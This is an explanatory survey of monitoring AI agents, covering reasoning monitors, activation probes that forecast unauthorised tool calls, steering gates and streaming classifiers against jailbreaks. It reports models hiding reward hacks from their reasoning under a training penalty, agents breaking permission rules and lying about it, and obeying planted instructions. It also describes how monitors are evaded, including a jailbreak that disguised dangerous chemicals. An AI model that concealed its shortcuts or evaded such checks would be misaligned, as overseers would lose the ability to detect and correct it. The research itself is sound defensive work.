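*Safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, would need to address this gap. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), developers must find out which dangerous things a model can do without its chain of thought. They would have to show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe through single forward passes, the computations that each produce one token. They would also have to keep the written reasoning readable as models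 change, or train another model to translate it.

Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile, and changes in how developers build models could remove it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth. A model with recurrent depth passes its internal numbers, called activations, through the same layers several times before it writes the next token, so it can do more computation without writing it down. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, warns that such techniques may make this kind of monitoring difficult or impossible, though the warning responds to a news story and is not based on measurements of the finished model. Probes could still read the activations, but a monitor that reads only text would have less information.

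Models with existing architectures are getting better at solving problems without written reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that this recent progress already makes the future of reasoning monitors uncertain. It also distinguishes three ways these monitors can fail.

The reasoning may lack the information needed to predict what the model will do. Suppose a monitor puts the chance of a deletion at 60 percent from the context alone. If the model then writes only that it will free some space, the monitor's best estimate is still about 60 percent, and a better monitor could not improve on it. In other cases, the reasoning contains the information, but people and other models can't easily understand the text. The monitor can also draw the wrong conclusion from clear text. A better monitor can fix that mistake and may help with text that is hard to understand, but fixing missing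 information requires changing the model.

### How training changes what the reasoning reveals

Training can remove information from a model's written reasoning, as happened in one run at Google. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning in that run. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended work, for instance by changing a test so that faulty code passes it.

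*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's report. During training, wording related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, but features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

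Together, the two changes could affect a monitor more than either would alone. If the 26 percent increase reflects an equal rise in the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts would have missed about four times as many hacks.

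Training reinforces whatever avoids the penalty, and a model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. In a comparable run at Google where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Google made both measurements on small runs that were not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs. Dragan and Popa cite the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

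The model mentioned about eight in nine of its hacks at the start of the run and almost two thirds at the end. A monitor that reads reasoning can therefore catch many hacks that a model openly discusses, even after training that makes the model mention fewer of them, but reasoning that mentions no hack is only weak evidence that there was none.

Training can also make a model easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* tests a training objective that rewards reasoning from which a monitor can predict the model's behaviour. The objective improved monitorability in several settings, whether or not the model's reasoning had previously become less informative. The paper links these gains to greater faithfulness, meaning that the written reasoning more closely reflects what led to the model's answer. It leaves open how well the gains last when developers train the model further for other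 purposes, as they usually do.

An operator therefore can't measure a reasoning monitor once and rely on the result for the next model, just as ProbGuard's chain doesn't carry over to a new agent. Measurements may also come only after a model is released. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of how far a model can control its own written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist.

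## Reading the model's internal state before the action is written

A model computes activations even when it writes no reasoning, so a monitor that could predict a tool call from its activations could intervene before the model generates the action. The monitor might also detect information that the written reasoning leaves out.

### Training a probe

Activations are lists of numbers, so researchers have to work out which patterns precede which actions. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) does this for the decision to call a tool. The researchers gave two open-weight reasoning models requests, some of which needed a tool. For each request, they recorded the activations at several layers and several points in the text, including just before the first token of reasoning. They labelled the request 1 if the model went on to call a tool and 0 if it did not.

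A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations at one layer and one token, usually thousands of them, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights 2 and −1. If the activations are 1.5 and 0.5, the total is 2.5 and the probe's estimated probability of a tool call is 92 percent. If they are 0.2 and 0.9, the total is −0.5 and the probability is 38 percent. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The researchers then test the probe on requests not used in training.

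Just before the first reasoning token, the probes had an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. The score dropped when the models were about 5 percent of the way through their reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end.

A probe can detect a pattern that accompanies a decision but does not influence it. To test for influence, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average activations before tool calls, subtracted the average before other responses, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it ran. This technique, called steering, flipped 7 to 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, while adding a direction taken from an unrelated task flipped none. In one case, a user asked for a song and the model correctly declined because its only tool set the volume. Under steering, it reasoned its way to using the tool and set the volume to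 100.

### How much models encode in advance

Other researchers have found traces of later output in activations. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) could read properties of a whole response from the activations at the end of the prompt, including its length, the number of reasoning steps and the answer to a multiple-choice question. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) decoded information equivalent to five or more future tokens in small models, which they describe as limited planning. Five tokens would probably not cover all of a tool call such as `delete_volume(volume="vol-7")`.

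Training affects how far ahead a probe can predict a model's output. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compares models trained on human feedback with their base models. Probes predicted the next few tokens more accurately in the feedback-trained models, partly because those models write more predictable text.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that probes at most layers and token positions could predict whether a model would call a tool. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) adds a second probe that classifies the coming action as low, medium or high risk, which is closer to what an operator needs.

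Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, trained probes to forecast a reasoning model's behaviours, such as refusing a request or obeying a planted instruction. After each sentence of a response, they had the model finish it ten times and counted how often the behaviour occurred. The probes learned to estimate that frequency from the model's activations. They correctly identified the more likely outcome 64 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the model and behaviour. A probe trained only on finished answers was much worse at forecasting, so an operator can't assume that a good detector of harmful text will also give early warning of it.

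### Forecasts and settled decisions

A forecast of the model's answer can be accurate on average even though the model could still give a different one. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) therefore defines commitment by the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, before testing whether a probe can read it. Conversely, Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice* that a reading taken before any output may still come after the model has in effect committed itself.

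Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how much is settled at each point without relying on a monitor. They replayed AgentDojo tasks up to the moment when an agent first read an attacker's instruction, then let the agent continue several times from exactly the same state. If every continuation ended the same way, the outcome was already settled. The measure is

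V = Var[p(s)] / (m(1 − m))

where p(s) is the chance that the agent obeys the attacker from state s, and m is the overall share of runs in which it obeys. V is 1 if each state always leads to the same outcome, and 0 if every state carries the same risk.

For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 when the model acted without reasoning and 0.62 when it reasoned first. V would be close to the second value, at 0.64, if an agent obeyed 90 percent of the time from half the states and 10 percent of the time from the other half. In that case, even a monitor that measured the risk of every state exactly could only reach an AUROC of 0.90, because the outcome also depends on tokens the model has not yet picked.

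Jia and colleagues also cut the reasoning off partway and resampled from there. On the banking tasks, the settled share was 66 percent when the agent read the instruction, and it rose to 78, 84 and 87 percent after 30, 50 and 70 percent of the reasoning. The values vary between models, so an operator would have to measure their own agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a V of only 0.52 even without reasoning.

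Other experiments show models changing their choice of action as they reason. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the probability of the action the model eventually took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the final quarter, and the model's preferred action changed six times on average before it settled. Small differences in wording can affect what a model does. Kortukov and colleagues give an example in which a model had a 70 percent chance of complying with a request if its reasoning began with "Okay, so I need to", but a 40 percent chance if it began with "Alright". Further reasoning changes little once a model has settled. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that almost all guesses after that point matched the final answer.

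An early reading therefore leaves more time to intervene but gives less information about what will happen. However, *Why2Speak* (2026) warns that a late reading, taken at the end of the reasoning, may pick up information copied from the text the model has just written, which a monitor could get by reading that text.

Jia and colleagues found that in the first fifth of the reasoning, probes did no better than simple classifiers that looked at the words. Reading activations might still have helped in some cases. In one banking run, every monitor that read the reasoning missed the attack. The first half of the reasoning never mentioned a password or the attacker's text, but the agent then changed the account password as the attacker wanted, and did so in all four resampled continuations.

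### Matched tasks that differ in one fact

To protect the backup in the disk-space example, a probe has to distinguish actions the agent is permitted to take from actions it is not. If it only predicted tool calls, or even deletions, it would also flag the removal of temporary files.

*The Agent Knew* tests this with pairs of tasks that are identical except for one fact. In one task, the finance department wants the monthly cloud bill below $5,000, and stopping a cluster of servers would achieve that. In the unauthorised version, the cluster's record shows that another team has reserved it and that nobody may stop it. In the authorised version, that fact is changed so that stopping the cluster is allowed. The 24 task templates cover areas such as data exports, access rights and backups. All the tools are simulated.

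The researchers ran four open-weight models with 20 to 30 billion parameters: Qwen3.8, Muse-Glimmer, Gemma-4 and gpt-oss. They preregistered their main tests, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before generating the data, and reported tests that failed.

Their main probe reads the activations at the end of the model's reasoning, just before the tool call begins. It was trained on violations and on two kinds of acceptable action: the agent's other actions, and the same critical action in the authorised version of the task, such as stopping a cluster when this was allowed. The authorised examples kept the probe from succeeding merely by recognising the type of action. A separate probe reads the activations just after the agent has seen the decisive fact.

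The researchers compared the probes with two monitors that read only text. One was a classifier trained on the same examples, and the other was a language model that read the agent's history and reasoning.

| Moment | Probe | Trained text classifier | Language model reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decisive fact appears | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Just after the agent reads it | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
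| After the reasoning, before the tool call | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |

The figures are AUROCs. Just after the agent reads the fact, the probe has a small but statistically significant lead over both text monitors. But it ranks a run that will end in a violation above one that won't only 58 percent of the time, so it would be of little use for stopping violations. At that point the agent had not yet written its plan, and most violations were at least one turn away.

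As the agent wrote its plan, the text became a better predictor of violations than the probe of the model's internal state. Two actions before a violation, the text classifier scored 0.714 and the probe scored 0.660, measured against the agents' other actions.

At the last moment all three monitors were accurate. The language model slightly outperformed the probe on the cases both judged, and the probe's small lead over the text classifier could be due to chance. The probe was best at separating violations from other kinds of action, with an AUROC of 0.985. It scored 0.916 at separating violations from authorised versions of the same action, while the text monitors scored about 0.95. That is unsurprising, because by then the context showed whether the action was permitted and the reasoning contained the plan.

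When the researchers told some agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning, the probes were clearly better than the language model at forecasting whether an agent would later lie about what it had done. But the language model flagged more of the violating turns themselves, 96 percent compared with the probe's 85 percent.

### Why no monitor can do better before the fact appears

*The Agent Knew* proves that the score of about 0.5 in the first row of the table is a mathematical limit. The two versions of a task start with the same instructions, tools and random seed for picking tokens, so the agent takes the same first action in both. Until the decisive fact appears, each action has the same result in both versions, so the agent's context stays the same and it takes the same next action.

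Activations depend only on the context and the model's weights. If two contexts are identical, so are their activations, and any monitor that reads the context or the activations must give both versions the same score. Every comparison is then a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A larger probe or more training data wouldn't help. In the experiments, the measured AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.51.

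The harness can get around the limit by getting the missing fact from another source, for example by looking up the "backup" tag itself. In one experiment with gpt-oss, researchers combined a detector with a check that fetched the decisive fact. Violations fell from 13.7 to 4.2 percent of episodes, but the share of tasks the agent completed also fell, by 4.6 percentage points.

### What the gate prevented

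The researchers then used the main probe to control a gate. When the agent proposed a tool call, software scored the activations from just before the call. If the score was above a threshold, the gate discarded the proposal and had the model write the turn again under steering. If the probe flagged a later proposal in the same run, the gate sent it to an approver, who decided whether to allow it.

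This design reads its signal before the model writes the call, but the gate responds only afterward, so the experiment shows that the gate can stop a call before it is executed. An operator could probably steer the model earlier. In the disk-space example, the reasoning ends at 2.6 seconds, and the probe's calculation takes less than 20 microseconds once the activations are available, so the software could steer the model before the first token of the call. *The Agent Knew* does not test that arrangement. The approval request would still have to come after the call is written, because an approver needs a written proposal to judge.

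The table shows how often runs ended in a violation with and without the gate, and how often agents completed the authorised version of the task.

| Model | Violations without gate | Violations with gate | Authorised tasks completed without gate | Authorised tasks completed with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 70% | 9% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 | 41% | 7% | 95.5% | 95% |
| Muse-Glimmer | 35% | 20% | 100% | 99.5% |
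| gpt-oss | 78% | 60% | 93% | 93.5% |

The effect is large for two models and modest for gpt-oss, which still broke the rules in most of these runs. The rates without the gate are high because the researchers resumed each unauthorised task just before a point where the agent had broken the rules in an earlier run. In 2 to 13 percent of ordinary runs, the agents broke the rules after reading the decisive fact.

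The simulated approver applied each task's permission rule, which makes it more reliable than a tired engineer would be. However, most of the effect did not depend on the approver. In a version without one, the gate steered every flagged action, and Gemma-4's violations still fell from 68 to 15 percent, although completion of authorised tasks fell from 100 to 94 percent.

Checking only once worked badly. On Gemma-4, gating a single turn cut the violation rate in that turn from 41 to 5.5 percent, but when the runs continued for six more turns, 70 percent of the prevented violations happened after all. The context that had led the agent towards the violation was still there, so the gate had to check every action.

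A gate controlled by the language model that read the agent's text prevented about as many violations in a single turn as one controlled by the probe. The probe's advantage here is therefore speed. A call to the language model took 33 seconds, longer than the average turn of the three agents the researchers timed. Scoring an action with the probe took less than a tenth of a second, even with an extra pass through the model to collect the activations.

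### How many alarms are right

The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would flag 10 percent of authorised critical actions. On new data it flagged 7 to 14 percent of these, and 84 to 98 percent of violations. As in the earlier example of 10,000 tool calls, many flags will still be wrong if violations are rare. If a share r of all actions are violations, and the probe flags a share d of violations and a share f of acceptable actions, then

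share of flags that are right = d·r / (d·r + f·(1 − r))

The table applies this to 1,000 actions, with 90 percent detection and 10 percent false alarms.

| Violations | Violations caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 130 (13%) | 117 | 87 | 57% |

The 2 and 13 percent rates for Qwen3.8 and Gemma-4 are per episode. An episode contains many actions, so the share of actions that are violations would be lower, and a smaller share of flags would be correct. However, the 10 percent false-alarm rate is pessimistic for ordinary work, because it applies to actions that look exactly like violations. Most of an agent's actions only read a file or run a harmless query, and the probe seldom flags those.

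Because so many flags are false alarms, the response to a flag has to cause little disruption. Having the model rewrite a turn takes a few seconds. At the lower rate, halting the agent at every flag would stop about five acceptable actions for each violation.

### Detecting an error without correcting it

Steering worked in these experiments, but it doesn't work on every kind of mistake. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of hallucination, false statements that a model presents as fact. They asked seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, 500 trivia questions and trained probes to predict from the activations whether the answer would be wrong.

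In the four largest models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.66 before the first token of the answer, which is a real but weak signal. The signal was significantly stronger there than four tokens later in only two of the seven models, and in only one after correcting for multiple tests. Once the answer existed, the probability the models had assigned to their own words was a better predictor than the probes in the five largest models. For Pythia-6.9B, this probability had an AUROC of 0.761, compared with 0.660 for the best probe reading at any position. The probes' only advantage was that they could give a warning before the answer existed.

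Roy and colleagues then tried to correct the answers by steering along the direction the probe had found. They tested six strengths on each of the seven models, but steering corrected none of the wrong answers.

The method may be part of the explanation. They steered at one layer and one token position, whereas the gate in *The Agent Knew* steered at five layers and throughout the turn. The difference in tasks probably matters more. An agent about to stop another team's cluster can do something else instead, such as ask for permission, but a model that doesn't know who won a battle has no correct answer to be steered towards.

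The best direction for detecting a behaviour may also be the wrong one for changing it. *The Agent Knew* found that steering along the direction that forecast false reports did not make the reports more honest. Steering along a second, almost unrelated direction, found by comparing honest and false reports written from the same starting point, cut false reports from 71 to 44 percent in one test.

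Kortukov and colleagues avoid the problem by not changing the activations. Their system has the model write several versions of the next sentence and keeps the one with the best forecast. This reduced the share of responses in which one model followed a planted instruction from 61.6 to 28.2 percent, with little loss of quality. For another model, the share fell only from 86 to 77.7 percent. The method can only choose among sentences the model generates, and generating the discarded ones takes extra compute.

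An operator can also use a forecast without changing what the model is inclined to do. The harness could remove a deletion tool for one turn, look up a missing fact or ask a person to step in. A wrong forecast then causes a delay instead of a distorted answer.

### Access to the model and transfer to new tasks

A customer who uses a model through an interface that returns only text cannot read the model's activations, so they depend on the provider to build the probe, choose the threshold and act on the result.

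A possible substitute for probing the agent itself is to have an open model read the agent's transcript and to probe that model's internal state. *The Agent Knew* reports an AUROC of 0.86 with Qwen3.8 as the reader and gpt-oss as the agent. With published transcripts of closed models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the AUROC was 0.59, which was not significantly better than chance.

Probes can also fail on tasks that differ from their training examples. When the researchers left one family of tasks out of the training data and tested the probe on it, its AUROC averaged 0.81, compared with 0.90 for a probe trained on all families. The probe transferred well to rules about access rights, but on rules about budgets and service limits its AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also tested how well ten probes predicted whether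 a model would go on to write a certain marker. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, and one that scored 0.931 on a single benchmark was worse than guessing on another.

On AgentDojo, the probe trained on the matched tasks flagged only 7 to 9 percent of the calls that agents made on an attacker's behalf, no better than its false-alarm rate. The attacker's instructions carried the user's name, and the agents treated them as genuine. The authors conclude that the probe responds to whether the agent considers an action unauthorised.

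Retraining the probe on 29 AgentDojo tasks largely fixed this. On 68 new tasks, the gate cut successful attacks on Gemma-4 from 11.7 to 5.7 percent and on gpt-oss from 28.5 to 17.5 percent. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The researchers could retrain the probe because they had examples of the attack.

On a customer-service benchmark, gpt-oss mostly broke rules that it had never checked. The gate did not reduce violations, which occurred in 14.2 percent of episodes without it and 15 percent with it. It would also make no difference for an agent that deletes `vol-7` because it has mistaken the volume for a spare copy. The agent's activations may contain no trace of a forbidden action, because the action is allowed according to the agent's context.

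A low score is therefore weak evidence that an action is safe. Sion points out that one probe's failure on the cases tested does not prove that the model lacks the information. In Sion's experiment, a probe for the path that a model had not chosen was right in 2 percent of pairs, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice was right in 19.5 percent.

*The Agent Knew* also did not test agents that had learned to hide from the probe, and it cites research in which models learned to evade monitors of this kind. If a developer penalised a model whenever the probe raised an alarm, training could reward activations that the probe misclassifies, much as Google's accidental penalty rewarded reasoning that left out the shortcuts. Keeping the probe's scores out of training would remove that particular pressure.

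## Stopping output while it is being written

Once a model starts writing, a monitor can assess the partial output rather than relying only on forecasts. A streaming classifier updates its assessment with every new token and can stop the model partway through. Its input can be the text, the model's activations or both. It controls only whether the model continues, unlike constrained decoding, which restricts which token the model can write next.

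### From a score to a stop

After the model writes each token, the classifier scores the output so far, and software averages that score with recent ones. If the average is above a threshold, the software stops the model. Otherwise the model writes the next token.

The average protects against single words that look alarming out of context, such as "kill", which is also an ordinary command for ending a computer program. A common choice is the exponential moving average:

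new average = α × new score + (1 − α) × old average

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how quickly the average responds to new scores. Suppose α is 0.5, the average starts at 0 and the threshold is 0.6. If four tokens score 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the averages are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the model continues. If they score 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the averages are 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and the software stops the model at the third token. Without averaging, it would have stopped at the second token in both cases. Averaging therefore prevents a false alarm here but delays the correct stop by one token.

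In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic averaged a probe's scores over 16 tokens during training. They found that much shorter and much longer windows both let more attacks through. A call such as `delete_volume(volume="vol-7")` is about ten tokens long, so a 16-token average taken at the end of the call would still include some of the reasoning before it.

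A probe can miss an attack if it averages its scores over too much text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple probe that averaged over the whole prompt. This probe missed 99 percent of the attacks in very long prompts. A probe that used the highest value of a moving average instead missed less than 2 percent of these attacks but flagged 14 percent of harmless long prompts.

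### Half a tool call and half an answer

If the software stops the model partway through a tool call, the harness can discard the fragment without affecting the volume. A response with several tool calls is riskier, because if the harness dispatches each call as soon as it can parse it, stopping the model during the second call doesn't undo the first.

When an answer is streamed, stopping the model doesn't take back the text already sent, so even a short delay between flagging the answer and stopping it can matter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a software error that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. That is roughly 100 words, enough for several steps of a recipe. One attack that seemed to have defeated the classifier had relied on this error.

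Buffering, or holding back the most recent tokens, can keep the start of a harmful passage from the reader. Suppose the passage begins at token 200 and the average crosses the threshold at token 230. Without a buffer, the reader has already received 30 tokens of the passage. A 40-token buffer would hold all of them back, but at 100 tokens a second it would delay all text by 0.4 seconds. A longer buffer gives the monitor more time to detect a harmful passage but increases the delay.

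A smaller precaution is to hold each token only until the software has scored it, so that no unscored token reaches the reader. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, did this when they tested the Iris Cyber Probe, which they built at the AI company Reflection AI. In the example, however, the software would still release tokens 200 to 229, because the average was below the threshold when it scored them.

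### How well the main systems work

The table gives results for four systems that look for misuse by people. The figures are not directly comparable, because each group of researchers tested with its own attacks and harmless examples.

| System | What it reads | Result on harmful cases | Acceptable cases flagged | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Text of the prompt and output | System refused over 95% of automated attacks | 0.38% more conversations refused | 23.7% more compute |
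| Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | Activations at every token, plus the text of suspicious exchanges | 1.4% of recorded attacks succeeded against the probe alone | 0.05% of real queries | About 1% more compute |
| Gemini probe (2026) | Activations from the prompt | Caught 91% of short attacks and 58% of disguised ones | 0.7% of coding prompts, 6.7% of harmless security questions | Less than 1/10,000 the cost of checking with a language model |
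| Iris Cyber Probe (2026) | Activations at every token of the prompt and output | Caught 93.1% of harmful passages | 5.4% of harmless sessions | 0.6% lower throughput, plus one GPU for every four |

Anthropic built the first two systems to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The systems are mainly meant to keep the model from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Their name comes from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content, which language models use to generate training examples.

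In the 2025 system, one classifier checks the prompt and another scores the output at every token. Sharma and colleagues had people attack a prototype for more than 3,000 hours, and nobody found a method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. However, the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which made it too restrictive to deploy. The table's figures are for a later, practical version, which the researchers tested only with automated attacks.

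The 2025 output classifier also missed some attacks because it read the answer without the question. Attackers could get the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless by itself. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a classifier that reads the question and answer together. This cut the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand queries, but made the classifiers 50 percent more expensive to run.

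They then cut the cost by working in two stages. A probe scores every token from the model's activations. If the score crosses a threshold, a separate language model reads the exchange, and the software combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's threshold can be low because an alarm leads to a closer check instead of a refusal. In a month-long test on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges for that check, roughly a hundred times as many as the whole system flagged. Human attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. The added compute is about 1 percent, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*.

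These results don't show how early the alarms came. In the tests on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point, even in the last sentence. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

The Gemini probe, by contrast, always gives its result before the first output token, because it reads only the prompt. Kramár and colleagues built it to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has used their findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The probe did worst on attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Passing the 8 percent of prompts with the least certain probe results to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

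Kramár and colleagues did not study whether a probe could flag an output partway through, but they show how their type of probe could keep its score up to date cheaply. The score is a weighted average of a value for each token, and a new token changes it as follows:

A(n+1) = A(n) + β × (v − A(n))

Here v is the new token's value and β is its share of the total weight. If the current score is 0.2, v is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the new score is 0.27. The software doesn't have to reread earlier tokens.

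The Iris Cyber Probe runs while the model writes. It keeps a compact summary of the conversation and updates it at every token, so an earlier message can affect how the probe scores a later one. Alfano and colleagues trained it on conversations that a language model had divided into passages, each labelled harmful or harmless. They wanted the score to rise at a harmful request, fall if the model refuses, and rise again if the model later starts to help. Similar probes they trained with one label per conversation were slightly better at identifying harmful conversations but much worse at locating the harm.

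At the setting in the table, a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7 percent of the harmful passages, about 20 percentage points less than the probe. But on isolated requests about cyberattacks, Kimi K3 and two other language models outperformed the probe when the researchers allowed few false alarms, so the first result does not mean that probes are generally better than language models.

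### Why a probe adds less delay

A separate guard model often checks the prompt before the main model starts and the response after it finishes. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, compare the total time for this arrangement with the time for a probe:

L_guard = T_pf + T_llm + T_rf + 2T_net

L_probe = max(T_llm, T_probe)

T_pf, T_rf and T_llm are the times taken by the prompt filter, the response filter and the main model, and T_net is the network delay for each filter. The first formula is a sum because the steps run one after another. The second uses the longer of two times because the probe runs while the model generates its output.

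Suppose the model takes 500 milliseconds, each filter takes 100 and each network delay is 20. With two filters and two network delays, the guard arrangement takes 500 + 200 + 40 = 740 milliseconds. Khatri and colleagues measured less than 1 millisecond for their probe and typically 50 to 500 milliseconds for generation, so with the probe the total stays at about 500 milliseconds.

Part of this advantage comes from running alongside the model, which a separate classifier can also do, as Anthropic's 2025 output classifier did by scoring tokens as they appeared. The rest comes from reusing activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

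The second formula is still too optimistic for a busy service, because it leaves out the time tokens spend waiting for their scores and any competition for hardware. Alfano and colleagues measured both effects with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared one of the main model's GPUs, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and the median time for a whole response from 3.16 to 3.72 seconds. When the probe had its own GPU, the median response took 3.50 seconds, about 11 percent longer than without the probe, although the service's total output fell by only 0.6 percent.

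Khatri and colleagues also state that a probe could end a harmful response early, but their experiments don't test this. They gave each text a single score at its last token, using one model with 8 billion parameters.

### Stopping earlier means more mistakes

Early tokens often provide little evidence of whether an answer will be harmful. Two answers can open with the same harmless paragraph before one of them explains how to make a weapon. During that paragraph, a classifier that uses only the text cannot tell them apart.

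The training method determines what a classifier does with such an opening. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to predict, from each partial output, whether the complete output would be harmful. If half of the answers with a given opening turn harmful, this kind of training pushes the score for the opening towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful yet. Cunningham and colleagues instead give each token a training weight that grows with its score:

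weight of token t = exp(z_t / τ) / (sum of exp(z_u / τ) over all tokens u)

Here z is the averaged score before conversion into a probability, and τ controls how strongly the weights differ. If τ is 1, a token with a score of 2 counts about 148 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, even if the answer later becomes harmful. This should reduce false alarms, but the alarm can only come once the harmful part appears.

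An operator can get earlier alarms by lowering the threshold. In this invented example, a classifier scores four answers to questions about computer security:

| Answer | After 20 tokens | After 40 | After 60 | After 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Harmful B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Harmless C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Harmless D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the software stops A after 40 tokens and B after 60, but it also stops C after 40. With a threshold of 0.8, it stops A after 60 and B after 80, and lets both harmless answers finish. The lower threshold therefore stops each harmful answer 20 tokens earlier, but it also cuts off one of the two harmless ones. No threshold could stop A after 40 tokens without also stopping C, because their scores are identical up to that point.

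On real data, the Iris Cyber Probe shows the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. Alfano and colleagues chose one threshold to flag at most 1 percent of harmless sessions in a calibration set, and another to flag at most 5 percent. They then tested both on new sessions.

| Result on new sessions | 1% threshold | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages flagged | 65.0% | 93.1% |
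| Harmless passages flagged | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Harmful sessions flagged | 80.2% | 94.1% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 1.0% | 5.4% |

Suppose a service has 10,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. The stricter threshold flags about 80 harmful sessions and 97 harmless ones, while the looser one flags about 94 and 539. The looser threshold therefore catches about 14 more harmful sessions but interrupts about 440 more harmless ones. These estimates come from a test whose harmless sessions were difficult cases. On a separate set of ordinary coding sessions, the probe flagged only 0.09 percent at the stricter threshold and 0.56 percent at the looser one. At those rates, the service would have about 9 and 55 false alarms.

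The looser threshold never gives a later first alarm than the stricter one, because any score that crosses the stricter one also crosses the looser one. Even so, of 2,828 harmful sessions, the first alarm came before the first harmful passage in only 10 percent, during it in 56 percent and after it in 28 percent, while 6 percent had no alarm. Some alarms that seem early may reflect harm that the labelling model missed. An alarm during the harmful passage may also have come too late to interrupt a tool call, because one passage can contain both the reasoning and the call.

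A monitor that waits for the complete response can use all of it as evidence but can't stop the model from writing it. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, these assessments flag 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. They can direct human reviewers to a conversation, but if the answer was streamed, the user already has it.

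### Misuse by users and unauthorised actions by agents

When a user wants help with an attack, the request often provides most of the evidence. Alfano and colleagues replayed 1,282 attacks that had succeeded against their model, all made by an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. The Iris Cyber Probe flagged 1,171 of them before the answer began, 24 during the answer and 87 not at all, so monitoring the answer added little. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, and someone who could test attacks against it might evade it more often.

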